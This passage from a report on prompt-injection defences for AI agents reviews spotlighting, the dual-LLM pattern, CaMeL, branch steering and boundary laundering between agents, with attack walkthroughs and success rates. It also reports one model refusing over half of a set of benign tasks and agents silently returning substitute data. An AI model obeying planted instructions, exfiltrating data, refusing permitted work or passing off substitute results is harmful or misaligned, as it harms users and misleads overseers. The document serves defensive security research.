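- Datamarking puts a special character between the document's words, so that the mark runs through the whole text.
- Encoding converts the document into a format such as base64, which a capable model can decode as it reads.

In each case the system prompt describes the marking and tells the model never to obey anything in the marked text.

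The evaluation used 1,000 synthetic documents containing variations of one simple attack, an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents, delimiters roughly halved the attack's success rate, which was about 60% without them. Datamarking cut the rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. GPT-3.5-Turbo did much worse at ordinary tasks on encoded text, but GPT-4 still performed well. The scoring slightly favoured the defences because a reply that both summarised the document and mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack.

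Hines and colleagues advised against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the symbols can type them. For datamarking, they suggested choosing a new mark at random for every request. If the mark has *k* characters from a set of *N*, an attacker has a 1 in *N*ᵏ chance of guessing it. For five characters from the 94 printable ones on a keyboard, the chance is about 1 in 7.3 billion.

That is only the chance of forging the mark, and an attack can succeed without forging it. The rule about the mark is an instruction, which the model may ignore just as it may ignore a role marker.

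Newer tests offer little evidence that labels work. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tested spotlighting on two open models in AgentDojo. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) used 90 injections disguised to match the topic of the surrounding text. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attacks | Model | No defence | Spotlighting |
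|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Gemma 4 12B | 39.5% | 43.9% |
| AgentDojo | Nemotron 3 Nano | 11.7% | 11.4% |
| Disguised | Haiku | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| Disguised | Llama | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Disguised | Gemini | 21.1% | 20.0% |

Spotlighting also reduced the share of tasks Gemma completed, from 84.5% to 80.4% without attacks and from 64.0% to 55.8% with them. The one sizeable improvement was on Haiku, where successful attacks fell from 13 to 6. But spotlighting reduced the success rate of undisguised attacks on Gemini from 38.9% to 11.1%, so it may help most when the text looks like an attack. Paraphrasing the untrusted text worked better than marking it, and disguised attacks then succeeded 3.3% to 10.0% of the time.

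Labels are much less effective against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. When Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting in AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. People in their public competition also found 265 successful attacks. Much the same kinds of attack worked with and without the defence, which suggests that attackers didn't need a special trick to get past the labels. This version of spotlighting used delimiters, so datamarking and encoding might work better, but both also depend on the model following the system prompt.

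Hines and colleagues acknowledged this limit and compared it to a problem in early telephone networks, which carried control signals and voices on the same line and separated them by frequency. This prevented accidental interference, but people who could imitate the control tones made free long-distance calls. Telephone companies solved the problem by moving the control signals to a separate channel. In 2024, Hines and colleagues saw no straightforward way to build such a channel into a language model.

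### Instructions in pieces

A system may also divide its checks, examining each document or tool result separately. An attacker can spread an instruction over several items so that none looks harmful, but the attack works only if the model finds the pieces, combines them and acts on the result. A designer might reasonably expect that to fail most of the time.

Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Inject*, tested this with seven models on email, GitHub and Slack tasks. No single piece contained the complete instruction, but the agents carried out the attacker's goal in 61.4% of cases on average, and in 40.7% to 47.6% when the pieces were in separate tool outputs. Complete instructions, refined by the same kind of automated search, succeeded in 32.8% of cases.

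The success rate varied widely by model. The attack succeeded in 8.6% of cases with GPT-5.6 Luna and 91.4% with Gemma 4 31B. With Luna, it never succeeded when the pieces were in separate outputs. None of the seven models was among the strongest of 2026, and the attacker could run the target agent up to 129 times for each goal. The experiment therefore doesn't give a rate for the best current assistants, but it does show that splitting an instruction doesn't necessarily weaken it.

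An attack split across several sources works because these agents are built to combine scattered information. To summarise the week's notes, an assistant has to connect a name in one file with a deadline in another and a decision in a third. An agent that didn't connect its sources would resist the attack but couldn't do the job. A filter could read the whole context at once, but it would have to recognise the combined instruction in a long text, which is also difficult for the model.

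### The dual-LLM pattern

The more promising approach is to keep untrusted text out of the context of any model that controls tools. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed doing this with two models and a controller. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller is ordinary software that passes values between them. If a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the system works like this:

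1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email, stores it in a variable, and tells the privileged model only the variable's name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of that variable.
4. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the summary in a second variable.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to display the second variable, and the user sees the summary.

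The privileged model never reads the email or the summary. A system that relies on labels is safe only if the model does not follow the hostile instructions it reads. In this design, even if the quarantined model follows them, it has no tools to carry them out. Willison advised developers to assume that the quarantined model might go rogue at any moment.

Some results can safely go back to the privileged model. If the quarantined model sorts an email into one of five categories, the controller can check that the model's output is exactly one of the five names and therefore contains no instruction.

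Brauchler presented a closely related design in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference. The design starts from the least-trusted-input rule and has three main parts. *Trust splitting* sends trusted operations to a model with high privileges and untrusted ones to a model with few or none. *Trust isolation* replaces untrusted text in the trusted model's context with a placeholder. *Datatype gating* lets a value pass to the trusted model only if it has a restricted form, such as a number, a choice from a list or a software object.

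In Brauchler's example, a shopper asks for a raincoat. The untrusted model reads customer reviews and recommends coat number 33. The trusted model receives only the coat's identifier, and the shopper confirms the purchase. A hostile review can't make the trusted model buy an extra item, because the trusted model never reads it. But fake reviews can still determine which coat the untrusted model recommends. The identifier would have the correct form, but the coat could still be a bad choice.

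Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that Willison's pattern has the same weakness. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepted the criticism and explained it with their example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address and send the document. The quarantined model extracts the address, but a hostile sentence in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the original plan and sends the document to the attacker.

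### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to close that gap. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", but a capability in CaMeL is a tag on a piece of data, whereas Hardy's was a reference that carries permission to use a file.

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request, in a restricted form of Python, before the system reads any untrusted data. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. Applied to the running example as if the assistant were a single agent, and supposing that the colleague is called Maria, the program might look like this:

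```
notes = read_folder("project notes", week="current")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these notes", notes)
colleague = look_up_contact("Maria")
send_mail(to=colleague, body=summary)
```

The program is already complete when its first line runs and brings the contractor's instruction into the system. The instruction may take over the quarantined model in the second line and fill the summary with nonsense. But it can't add a second `send_mail` call or change the recipient, which comes from the user's contacts.

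Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. An agent has it if its tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as descriptions of the tools. (A poisoned tool description would therefore undermine it.)

The interpreter also keeps track of provenance. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the tag on each value records where the value came from, its *sources*, and who may read it, its *readers*. The interpreter also tracks which values the program derived from which others. For the summary, a natural rule is

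sources(summary) = the union of the sources of all ten files,

readers(summary) = the people who may read every one of the ten files.

Policies are short functions that the interpreter runs just before a tool call, because some relevant facts are unknown until then. One policy might allow `send_mail` only if every recipient is allowed to read the data in the body. Under that policy, Maria gets the summary if she has access to the whole folder. Another might allow a recipient's address that comes from a trusted source and require the user's approval for any other.

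That second policy also deals with the steering-group attack, in which two innocent-looking files together direct the summary to an outsider. If the user asks the assistant to send the summary to the address in the notes, the address has a tag showing that it came from the folder, so the interpreter can stop and ask. Spreading the text over five files instead of one doesn't help the attacker, because the interpreter checks where the address came from and ignores how the files are worded.

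*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026), which revised its attacks against each defence, also found CaMeL the most effective defence overall. But for four of the five models tested, CaMeL reduced performance on ordinary tasks more than any other defence did. *AutoDojo*'s finding about ordinary tasks is probably more reliable, since it compared several defences on several models.

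Part of that loss follows from the design. A privileged model that never sees the notes can't plan a task whose steps are in them, such as "do whatever the action items ask". An agent that reads the notes as it works can attempt that task, but only by letting the notes determine its actions.

### Wrong data through a correct plan

An attacker who can't add a tool call can still try to change the values that pass through the existing ones. The contractor's file might give the wrong deadline, or cause the quarantined model to leave out a budget warning. The program then emails a false summary to the intended recipient.

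A policy on recipients would not prevent this, and a policy against untrusted text in outgoing mail would block the task itself, since the user asked for a summary of that text. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem, which is that an injection amounts to disinformation when the attacker's goal is the same kind of task as the user's. The remedy is then to check the facts, for instance against a source the contractor can't edit.

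Tool calls with specific arguments are, in principle, easier to protect. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested 108 attacks against an undefended agent and three versions of CaMeL. In these attacks, text in a field that outsiders can write changes how a model reads a trusted field. For example, text in the body of an email might change who the model identifies as the sender.

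| Version | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 49.1% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with ordinary policies | 23.1% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% |

The version without policies is essentially the dual-LLM pattern, and it halved the success rate. Adding ordinary policies stopped only two more of the 108 attacks. The researchers traced this to an implementation fault that dropped a value's tag when the quarantined model extracted the value from a tool's response, so the policies treated untrusted data as trusted. The fault can be fixed, but it shows how much the guarantee depends on code copying the tags correctly at every step.

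Strict mode also tracks *implicit flows*, in which data influences a result without being copied into it. For example, a program might set a variable to "urgent" if the notes mention a delay and to "routine" otherwise. Both words come from the trusted program, but the notes determine which one is chosen, so strict mode gives the variable the notes' tag.

Willison relays a suggestion from Debenedetti and colleagues that the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's own computer, since extracting data is easier than planning. That would be cheaper and would keep private files away from the company that runs the privileged model. It wouldn't weaken control-flow integrity, which doesn't depend on the quarantined model. But a smaller model may well be easier to trick into extracting the wrong address, which would make the policies more important.

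Somebody also has to write and update those policies. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden, along with the risk that users who get too many approval requests will start to approve everything. A survey of jailbreaks and agent defences, also titled *SoK*, describes two more gaps that remain even with correct policies. One is side channels. For example, an observer could learn something about a private file from whether the program fetched a certain page. The other is a series of steps that are each permitted but together have a bad result. One step might copy the notes to a shared page, and a later one might mail that page to a wider list.

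### Choosing among branches

The program for Maria's summary has no branches. Suppose the user had added, "and if the project is behind schedule, send it to the client as well." The program would contain a second `send_mail` call inside an *if* statement, and the quarantined model would have to decide from the notes whether the condition was true. The contractor could trigger the second mail by writing that the project was late. This wouldn't violate control-flow integrity as Peters-Gill and colleagues define it, because their definition allows untrusted data to select among branches already in the plan.

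Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, named this attack *branch steering*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a graphical interface. The planner can't see the screen, so it must plan a branch in advance for every situation the agent might meet, such as a login page or a cookie notice. In AgentDojo, CaMeL's plans averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. For graphical interfaces, the averages rose to 41.1 and 39.7, and roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran. Each fallback is an action the planner has approved and an attacker may be able to trigger.

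On 60 tasks, the agent solved 58% within three attempts when its plans included these branches, and 18% with simpler plans. Planning without seeing the screen still lowered its success rate. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do while watching the screen, the version that planned in advance solved 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five.

In one attack, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement led the agent to a site the attacker controlled. Most plans include closing cookie notices, so the attacker didn't have to guess much about the user's task. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the perception model's report against the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm it. Neither defence was reliable, and stricter checks blocked more legitimate actions. More specific attacks would be harder, because steering a bank transfer, for instance, might require several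 false readings that all fit the plan.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on tasks ranging from bank transfers to adjusting medical doses. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5% of the time against one with the dual-LLM split. The split agent had no policies and used a small perception model, so these numbers don't describe full CaMeL in an office assistant. But they show that the split alone gives little protection to an agent that works through a screen.

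One set of nine attacks in the benchmark was meant to introduce actions outside the plan, which a dual-LLM agent should make impossible. These also succeeded 89% of the time, probably because a click has no fixed meaning. The plan can specify a click, but the perception model determines where it lands, so the same planned step can open a tab or confirm a payment. Control-flow integrity is therefore much less useful when the tool is "click" than when it is "send mail to this address".

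Zingrillo and colleagues argue that such agents also need *data-flow integrity*, meaning that untrusted data cannot determine which branch the agent takes or the critical details of an action. Their system, COBRA, assigns each branch a list of permitted sites, tools and values before the agent looks at the screen. Software then checks every web request and tool call against that list. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of the split agent's performance on ordinary tasks.

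That result depends on the definition of a successful attack. An attack counted only if the harmful action broke the limits in force at the time, which are the limits COBRA enforces. If the plan permits mailing the client when the project is late, and the client's address is on the list, an attacker can still trigger the mail with a false statement about the schedule.

### Text that gets back to the privileged model

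The guarantee also disappears if the privileged model reads the quarantined model's output as ordinary text. Willison called preventing this "absolutely crucial" and warned that one careless feature could undo the whole design.

Such a feature is easy to add by accident. Suppose the user reads the summary and replies, "Make it shorter and send it to the rest of the team." Most chat software would include the earlier conversation, including the summary, in the next prompt. The privileged model would then read whatever the contractor had managed to put in the summary, just before planning new tool calls. Brauchler's design avoids this by keeping a placeholder in the trusted model's history in place of the text the user saw. An error message that quotes part of a file could cause the same problem if the software passed it back to the planner.

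The user can also carry the text across by copying a paragraph from the summary into a new request. Both the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL treat everything the user types as trusted, so neither would block the copied text.

Premise 3 holds only in a narrower form, for a single agent. If the model that writes the plan reads only trusted text, and ordinary software runs only that plan, then no document can add a tool call to it. This enforced split protects the agent's control flow but not the data that passes through it. A labelled split only makes the model less likely to obey injected instructions, and an attacker who adapts can make it more likely again.

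The assistant in the running example has separate agents but no enforced split, because the orchestrator reads the retrieval agent's summary as ordinary text. Withholding the mail tool from the retrieval agent therefore doesn't protect the project notes. Running CaMeL inside each of the three agents wouldn't be enough either, because of the boundary laundering that Peters-Gill and colleagues found between agents.

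## Why individually secure components can form an insecure system

Suppose the company rebuilds its assistant so that the orchestrator, the retrieval agent and the mail agent each run CaMeL. The contractor's file then can't add a tool call to the plan of the agent that opens it. The safety of the whole assistant then depends on premise 4, that a component's output is as trustworthy as the component itself. The mail agent relies on this premise whenever it treats a request from the orchestrator as a request from its user.

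### An email that nobody asked for

Peters-Gill and colleagues built almost exactly this arrangement. Their orchestrator directed a database agent, which could query a database of job applicants, and a notification agent, which could send emails and Slack messages. All three ran CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 as both the privileged and the quarantined model. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to go to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database also contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address. The attack went like this:

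1. The orchestrator's privileged model wrote a program that would get the records from the database agent, have the quarantined model summarise them, and ask the notification agent to send the summary to Julie.
2. The database agent returned the records, including the planted instruction. Its privileged model never saw them.
3. The orchestrator's quarantined model wrote the summary, and the instruction survived in it. The orchestrator's privileged model never saw the summary.
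4. The orchestrator's program pasted the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie.
5. The notification agent took the whole sentence as its user's request. Its privileged model read the planted instruction there and wrote a program that messaged Julie and then emailed the outsider.

The first two agents ran the same programs they would have run without the attack. Only the notification agent's plan changed, and that agent also followed CaMeL's rules, which allow a user's request to shape the plan. Someone auditing the three agents separately would find nothing wrong. The fault, called boundary laundering, is that untrusted data passed from one agent to another, and the receiving agent treated it as a trusted instruction.

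The agents in this experiment had no security policies. A rule that accepts addresses supplied by the user would have let the email through, because the notification agent's interpreter would have recorded the outsider's address as coming from the user. A fixed list of permitted recipients would have stopped the email.

### A proof that covers most hierarchies

Peters-Gill and colleagues extend control-flow integrity from one agent to a whole system. Every tool call by any agent must stay within a plan based only on trusted information, and "the user" now means the person who talks to the top agent.

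The theorem concerns hierarchies in which every agent except the top one has a single parent, which calls it as a tool and acts as its user. If such a hierarchy has at least two agents, and at least one tool returns untrusted results, the system lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent has it individually.

The proof needs two assumptions about what the agents can do:

- For any agent and any of its tools, some request makes the agent call the tool and return the result.
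- For any agent and any two of its tools, some request makes the agent call the first tool with given arguments and then call the second with arguments that depend on the first one's result. A child agent counts as a tool, and the two tools may be the same one.

Both are mild. They amount to saying that an agent can look something up and then use what it found.

Let *A* be the agent with the untrusted tool *T*. The hierarchy has at least two agents, so *A* has a child or a parent.

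**If *A* has a child**, then by the second assumption, some request makes *A* call *T* and then send the child an instruction that depends on the result. The child treats the instruction as if it came from its user, so the child's plan depends on untrusted data.

**If *A* has a parent**, then by the first assumption, some instruction makes *A* call *T* and return the result. By the second assumption, some request makes the parent send *A* that instruction and then call *A* again with a new instruction that depends on the result. On the second call, *A*'s plan depends on untrusted data.

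If the agent that receives the request is not at the top, applying the second assumption at each level above it gives a request that the person at the top could make with the same effect.

In the second case, an attacker doesn't need the mail agent. Suppose the orchestrator asks the retrieval agent for the project notes, finds that they mention a budget file, and asks the retrieval agent to open that file. The contractor may have written that mention, in which case the retrieval agent's second plan depends on the contractor's text.

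The theorem shows only that at least one request exposes the system. It doesn't estimate how often users make such requests or how often a model obeys planted text that reaches it this way. It also counts dependence as a violation even if no one exploits it. For example, opening the budget file breaks control-flow integrity even when the contractor is honest and the user would have wanted the file opened.

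*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a related result for safety in general, using pairs of agents that are each safe on every input when they run alone but unsafe together. For example, one agent might do something dangerous only when another agent sends it a particular number. It never receives a message when it runs alone, so no test of it in isolation would reveal the danger. A second agent that only sends numbers would also pass such tests.

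### How often the attack works

To measure the problem, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the AgentDojo benchmark into MultiAgentDojo. It keeps the 97 tasks and 35 attack goals, which cover office work, banking, Slack and travel, but an orchestrator directs two to four specialised agents in each area. Pairing every task with every attack goal in its area gives 949 attacked cases. The multi-agent setup barely affected task difficulty. Without attacks or CaMeL, five models completed an average of 71.7% of the tasks, compared with 71.0% in AgentDojo.

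The table shows the attack's success rate across the 949 cases. Multi-CaMeL is a version of CaMeL that also controls what passes between agents.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
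| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately therefore removed nearly all the successful attacks, although the resulting system is still insecure under the theorem. Attacks succeeded in about nine of 4,745 runs (0.2%), all through boundary laundering. In one task, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites. The orchestrator pasted the text of a web page into its request to the Slack agent, which obeyed an instruction in that text and sent a malicious link to someone else.

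These low rates probably understate the risk from boundary laundering. The benchmark used fixed attacks, whereas an attacker who knew about the weakness would write text meant to survive the orchestrator's summary. With CaMeL in each agent, GPT-4.1 also completed only 38% of the tasks when nobody was attacking, and a plan that fails early may never pass the planted text on.

The two strongest models did well without any protection, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as immunity, because adaptive attackers have broken every frontier model tried in large-scale tests. But because the strongest models did so well unprotected, the benchmark can't show what multi-CaMeL adds for them. Even for the older models, multi-CaMeL prevented only about nine more attacks than ordinary CaMeL, so the case for it rests mostly on its design.

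### Separate channels for instructions and data

Under ordinary CaMeL, a parent agent sends its child a single piece of text. In the running example, the orchestrator's program might contain this line:

```
mail_agent(f"Send this summary to Maria: {summary}")
```

Multi-CaMeL splits the call in two:

```
mail_agent(
    message="Send the content to the recipient.",
    variables={"recipient": "Maria", "content": summary},
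)
```

The mail agent's privileged model reads only the message. Its program can fetch the variables later and pass them to the mail tool, but the privileged model never reads their contents.

The orchestrator's privileged model could still write the first version by mistake, so Peters-Gill and colleagues make the interpreter enforce the split. The interpreter rejects any call whose message depends on a tool's output. It also keeps each variable's provenance when passing it to another agent, so a policy in the mail agent can detect that the summary came from the shared folder.

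The first rule alone restores control-flow integrity. The top agent's plan and its messages to its children depend only on the user's request, so each child's plan depends only on trusted text. The same holds at every level below. The earlier proof no longer works because it relies on a parent sending an instruction that depends on a tool's result.

The orchestrator can still use what the retrieval agent finds. It can pass the name of the budget file as a variable, with a fixed message telling the retrieval agent to open that file. It can also choose between two messages it wrote in advance, though an attacker can still influence that choice. Control-flow integrity permits this kind of influence, which is called branch steering.

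Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's current interpreter misses some cases in which an untrusted condition affects a value, and multi-CaMeL inherits the fault. The guarantee also covers only tree-shaped hierarchies. Agents that share a memory, message each other as equals or keep a history between calls would need further rules. For example, a history could carry the contractor's text from an earlier job into the context of a later one.

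Multi-CaMeL also makes agents less useful. The table shows the share of MultiAgentDojo tasks that each model completed when there were no attacks. The row for Fable 5 covers only the 45 tasks that it never refused. It refused 52 of the 97, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (45 tasks) | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
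| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drop in task completion as modest for the strongest models. That is accurate for Fable 5 on these 45 tasks but understates the drop for GPT-5.5, which lost about 21 percentage points even though no attacks had succeeded against it without the defense. Most of the loss comes from CaMeL itself. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. GPT-5.5 lost only 8 points in total on that benchmark, while Fable 5 lost about 20.

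Most failures happened because the agents had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. Peters-Gill and colleagues count the website task as completed in a multi-CaMeL run, although the orchestrator wrote its feedback into the plan before either page had loaded. It complimented one person on a clean design and the other on engaging posts, but each page held only a couple of sentences.

Premise 4 can also fail without an attacker. In several maintenance tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar instead. The parent, whose plan was already fixed, continued as if it had received the data it had requested.

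### When protecting each agent is enough

Securing each agent separately can stop attacks that depend on hijacking a particular agent. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attack on another team of orchestrator, database agent and notification agent. The database had a public table and a private one containing employees' social security numbers. Access controls kept the private table from anyone without permission, so the attacker planted text in the public table and waited for an authorised user to ask an ordinary question, such as which department somebody worked in.

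The database agent read the planted text while answering and fetched the private numbers using the authorised user's access. It then passed the numbers to the orchestrator with a request to send them on, and the notification agent emailed them to the attacker. Every access control worked as intended. Like Hardy's compiler, the database agent used a legitimate permission on behalf of the wrong party.

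Peters-Gill and colleagues repeated the attack with CaMeL in each agent, and it failed in all five trials. Five trials are weak evidence by themselves, since an attack that works 45% of the time would fail all five about 5% of the time. CaMeL's design is a better reason to expect the attack to fail. The attack needs the database agent to make an additional query to the private table, but CaMeL sets that agent's queries before the agent reads the planted text.

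In the job applicant attack, the notification agent already had the sensitive data because the user's own request had sent it there. The agent could also send data out, so the attacker needed only one more tool call from it. Running CaMeL in each agent therefore gives less protection to data that the task passes between agents than to data that the task doesn't use.

The original OMNI-LEAK experiments, which did not use CaMeL, also tested agents running on different models. The table shows the average number of user queries per leak for databases whose tables had 5, 20 or 100 rows. In these runs, the attacker didn't know how the database was organised.

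| Orchestrator | Database and notification agents | Queries per leak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 7, 7, 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 mini | 6, 6, 9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks |

Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack when it ran all three agents, but it gave no visible protection as an orchestrator over weaker agents. Naik and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the orchestrator received nothing that looked suspicious. In this test, the model that first read the planted text mattered far more than the orchestrator. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones might do better, but a company that uses cheaper models for its reading agents could have the same problem.

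Tests of single agents were a poor guide to the security of these systems, because adding an agent could raise or lower the risk. Naik and colleagues compared a database agent working alone with one under an orchestrator, using attacks that tried to copy private data into the public table. With GPT-4.1, the attack took 167 to 250 queries per success against the agent alone and 42 to 63 with the orchestrator added. Claude Sonnet 4 never failed alone but occasionally did under an orchestrator. Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly harder to attack under an orchestrator.

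A filter that checks messages between agents for suspicious wording would struggle with paraphrases, just as the orchestrator did. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) proves that provenance labels survive paraphrasing, because they record which sources contributed to a text rather than its wording. The proof assumes that the software attaches these labels to the sources and copies them to everything derived from those sources.

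### Do models trust other agents too much?

Boundary laundering happens because of where software puts text, but models may add to the problem by obeying other agents more readily than they obey people or documents. The best-known evidence comes from *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), in which Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tried to make agents with command-line access install malware. The malicious command arrived in a user's message, in a retrieved document, or in a request from another agent that had read such a document.

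The paper's headline figures changed a lot between versions. The first version tested 17 models. The revised version tested 18, using six prompts for each kind of delivery, and counted a model as vulnerable if any of the six worked. The last column gives the approximate share of individual prompts that worked, counted from the revised paper's detailed results.

| Source of the command | Vulnerable models, first version | Vulnerable models, revised version | Individual prompts that worked |
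|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 41.2% | 94.4% | 74% |
| Retrieved document | 52.9% | 83.3% | 58% |
| Another agent | 82.4% | 100.0% | 81% |

In the revised version, the gap between obeying a user and obeying another agent is one model out of 18, and the gap for individual prompts is also small. The first version seems to show that models are twice as likely to obey another agent as a user, but in its user test, the researchers asked the model to check the text for anything malicious and to run the command only if it seemed safe, which should make a model more careful.

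The averages don't show that some of the most resistant models obeyed more prompts from another agent than from a user or a document. Llama 4 refused all six prompts from a user and all six from a document, but obeyed four of the six from another agent. Claude Opus 4 obeyed two from a user, one from a document and five from another agent.

Lupinacci and colleagues attribute this to trust between agents. Another explanation is that the first agent passes on the command without the document around it, so the second agent sees less that looks suspicious, as happened to Claude Sonnet 4 in the OMNI-LEAK tests. A fair test of the two explanations would send the same words to the same model and change only the sender's label. The practical risk is similar either way, but training a model to be warier of other agents would help much less if the missing context is the cause.

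Sending an attack through another agent sometimes stopped it. When Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the command line with a tool meant only for checking whether a network address responds, attacks from user prompts and documents still worked on the three models they tested. Attacks through another agent failed because the second agent extracted the address and dropped the rest. They worked again with a more flexible file-search tool that could also run other programs.

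*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) ranks the channels differently. In its test, six agents analysed financial documents, and an attack succeeded if an agent did something outside its permitted role. Attacks through tool outputs succeeded in 43% of attempts, attacks through messages between agents in 31%, and attacks typed by a user in 19%. Cascading attacks, which disrupt how the orchestrator assigns tasks, combines results or stops a job, succeeded in 28%.

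These rates are high partly because Paul and Nandy tested three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and reported the highest rate among them for each type of attack. They also used different attacks for each channel, so the ranking may reflect the quality of the attacks as much as the agents' trust in each channel.

They also report that signing messages and recording their provenance cut the success rate of attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. They attribute the drop to the signatures, which an injected instruction can't forge. But signatures can't fully explain it, because some of the attacks involve a compromised agent, which would sign its own messages. The provenance records may explain the rest, but they weren't tested separately. The success rate of attacks through tool outputs stayed at 43%.

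*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents treat all incoming messages the same and never judge whether they are trustworthy. This fits poorly with Llama 4's behaviour, which varied sharply with the source, and with the pipeline that Safin and colleagues tested, where the Validator became more suspicious when it saw a forged approval. The paper did find that a small model's internal attention patterns separated bad messages from good ones more clearly than GPT-4o's ratings did. Its detector scores six qualities, such as accuracy, relevance and clarity, but none concerns where a message came from. A clear, relevant sentence giving a plausible but wrong email address could easily pass.

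Injected text doesn't always spread. In small tests reported in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), attempts to extract a secret from a group chat of agents mostly failed. One agent revealed the secret, but the other two didn't repeat it. But in a system with a root agent and sub-agents, a prompt that failed in all five trials succeeded in three of five when the attacker repeated it up to 15 times.

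A system can also stay safe when one of its agents is wrong every time. In the pipeline that Safin and colleagues built, the Validator was compromised, but a separate policy check stopped the unsafe tasks. Testing the Validator alone would not have shown that the pipeline blocked them.

### The software between components

Standards such as MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents pass tasks to one another, create similar gaps. Each can meet its own security requirements and still be unsafe when combined with the other. *AgentRFC* (2026) gives the example of a bridge, a program that uses a tool's output from one protocol to decide which tasks to delegate in another. If the first protocol doesn't require the output to be cleaned, and the second treats delegation requests as legitimate, planted text can pass from a tool result into a delegated task.

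The same problem occurs within a single protocol. An MCP server can pass requests to a second server that the user doesn't know about. Text planted on the second server then reaches the user's agent through the first, and the agent has no way to check where the text came from.

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) checked eight mathematical models of combined protocols against 43 security requirements and found counterexamples to 30 of them. Real products may have extra safeguards, so this result doesn't give their failure rate, but the counterexamples fall into recurring patterns. For instance, two protocols may have different rules about what a user's consent covers, and the bridge between them resolves the difference without any notice. Chaining MCP servers can also erase the distinctions between sources, levels of trust and login credentials.

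A correct safety check can still fail if circumstances change after it. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes approvals that are valid when one component grants them but no longer apply when another component acts. In the running example, the user might approve an email to the project mailing list, and the contractor might join the list before the mail agent sends it. The email would then go to someone the user never approved, even though the approval was genuine and the mail agent used the right list.

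Responsibility for such failures is often unclear. The analysis of combined protocols found that the most security-critical code is often in the bridge, which the two protocols' security rules usually don't cover. The designers of both protocols can therefore do their work correctly while the company that connects the protocols remains exposed.

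## EchoLeak and other failures in deployed products

Companies that sell assistants surround the model with filters, permissions and confirmation prompts, most of which laboratory experiments leave out. Failures in deployed products are therefore a more realistic test of the safety argument. But they are poor evidence of how often attacks succeed, because researchers publish the attacks that worked and companies seldom publish the ones they blocked.

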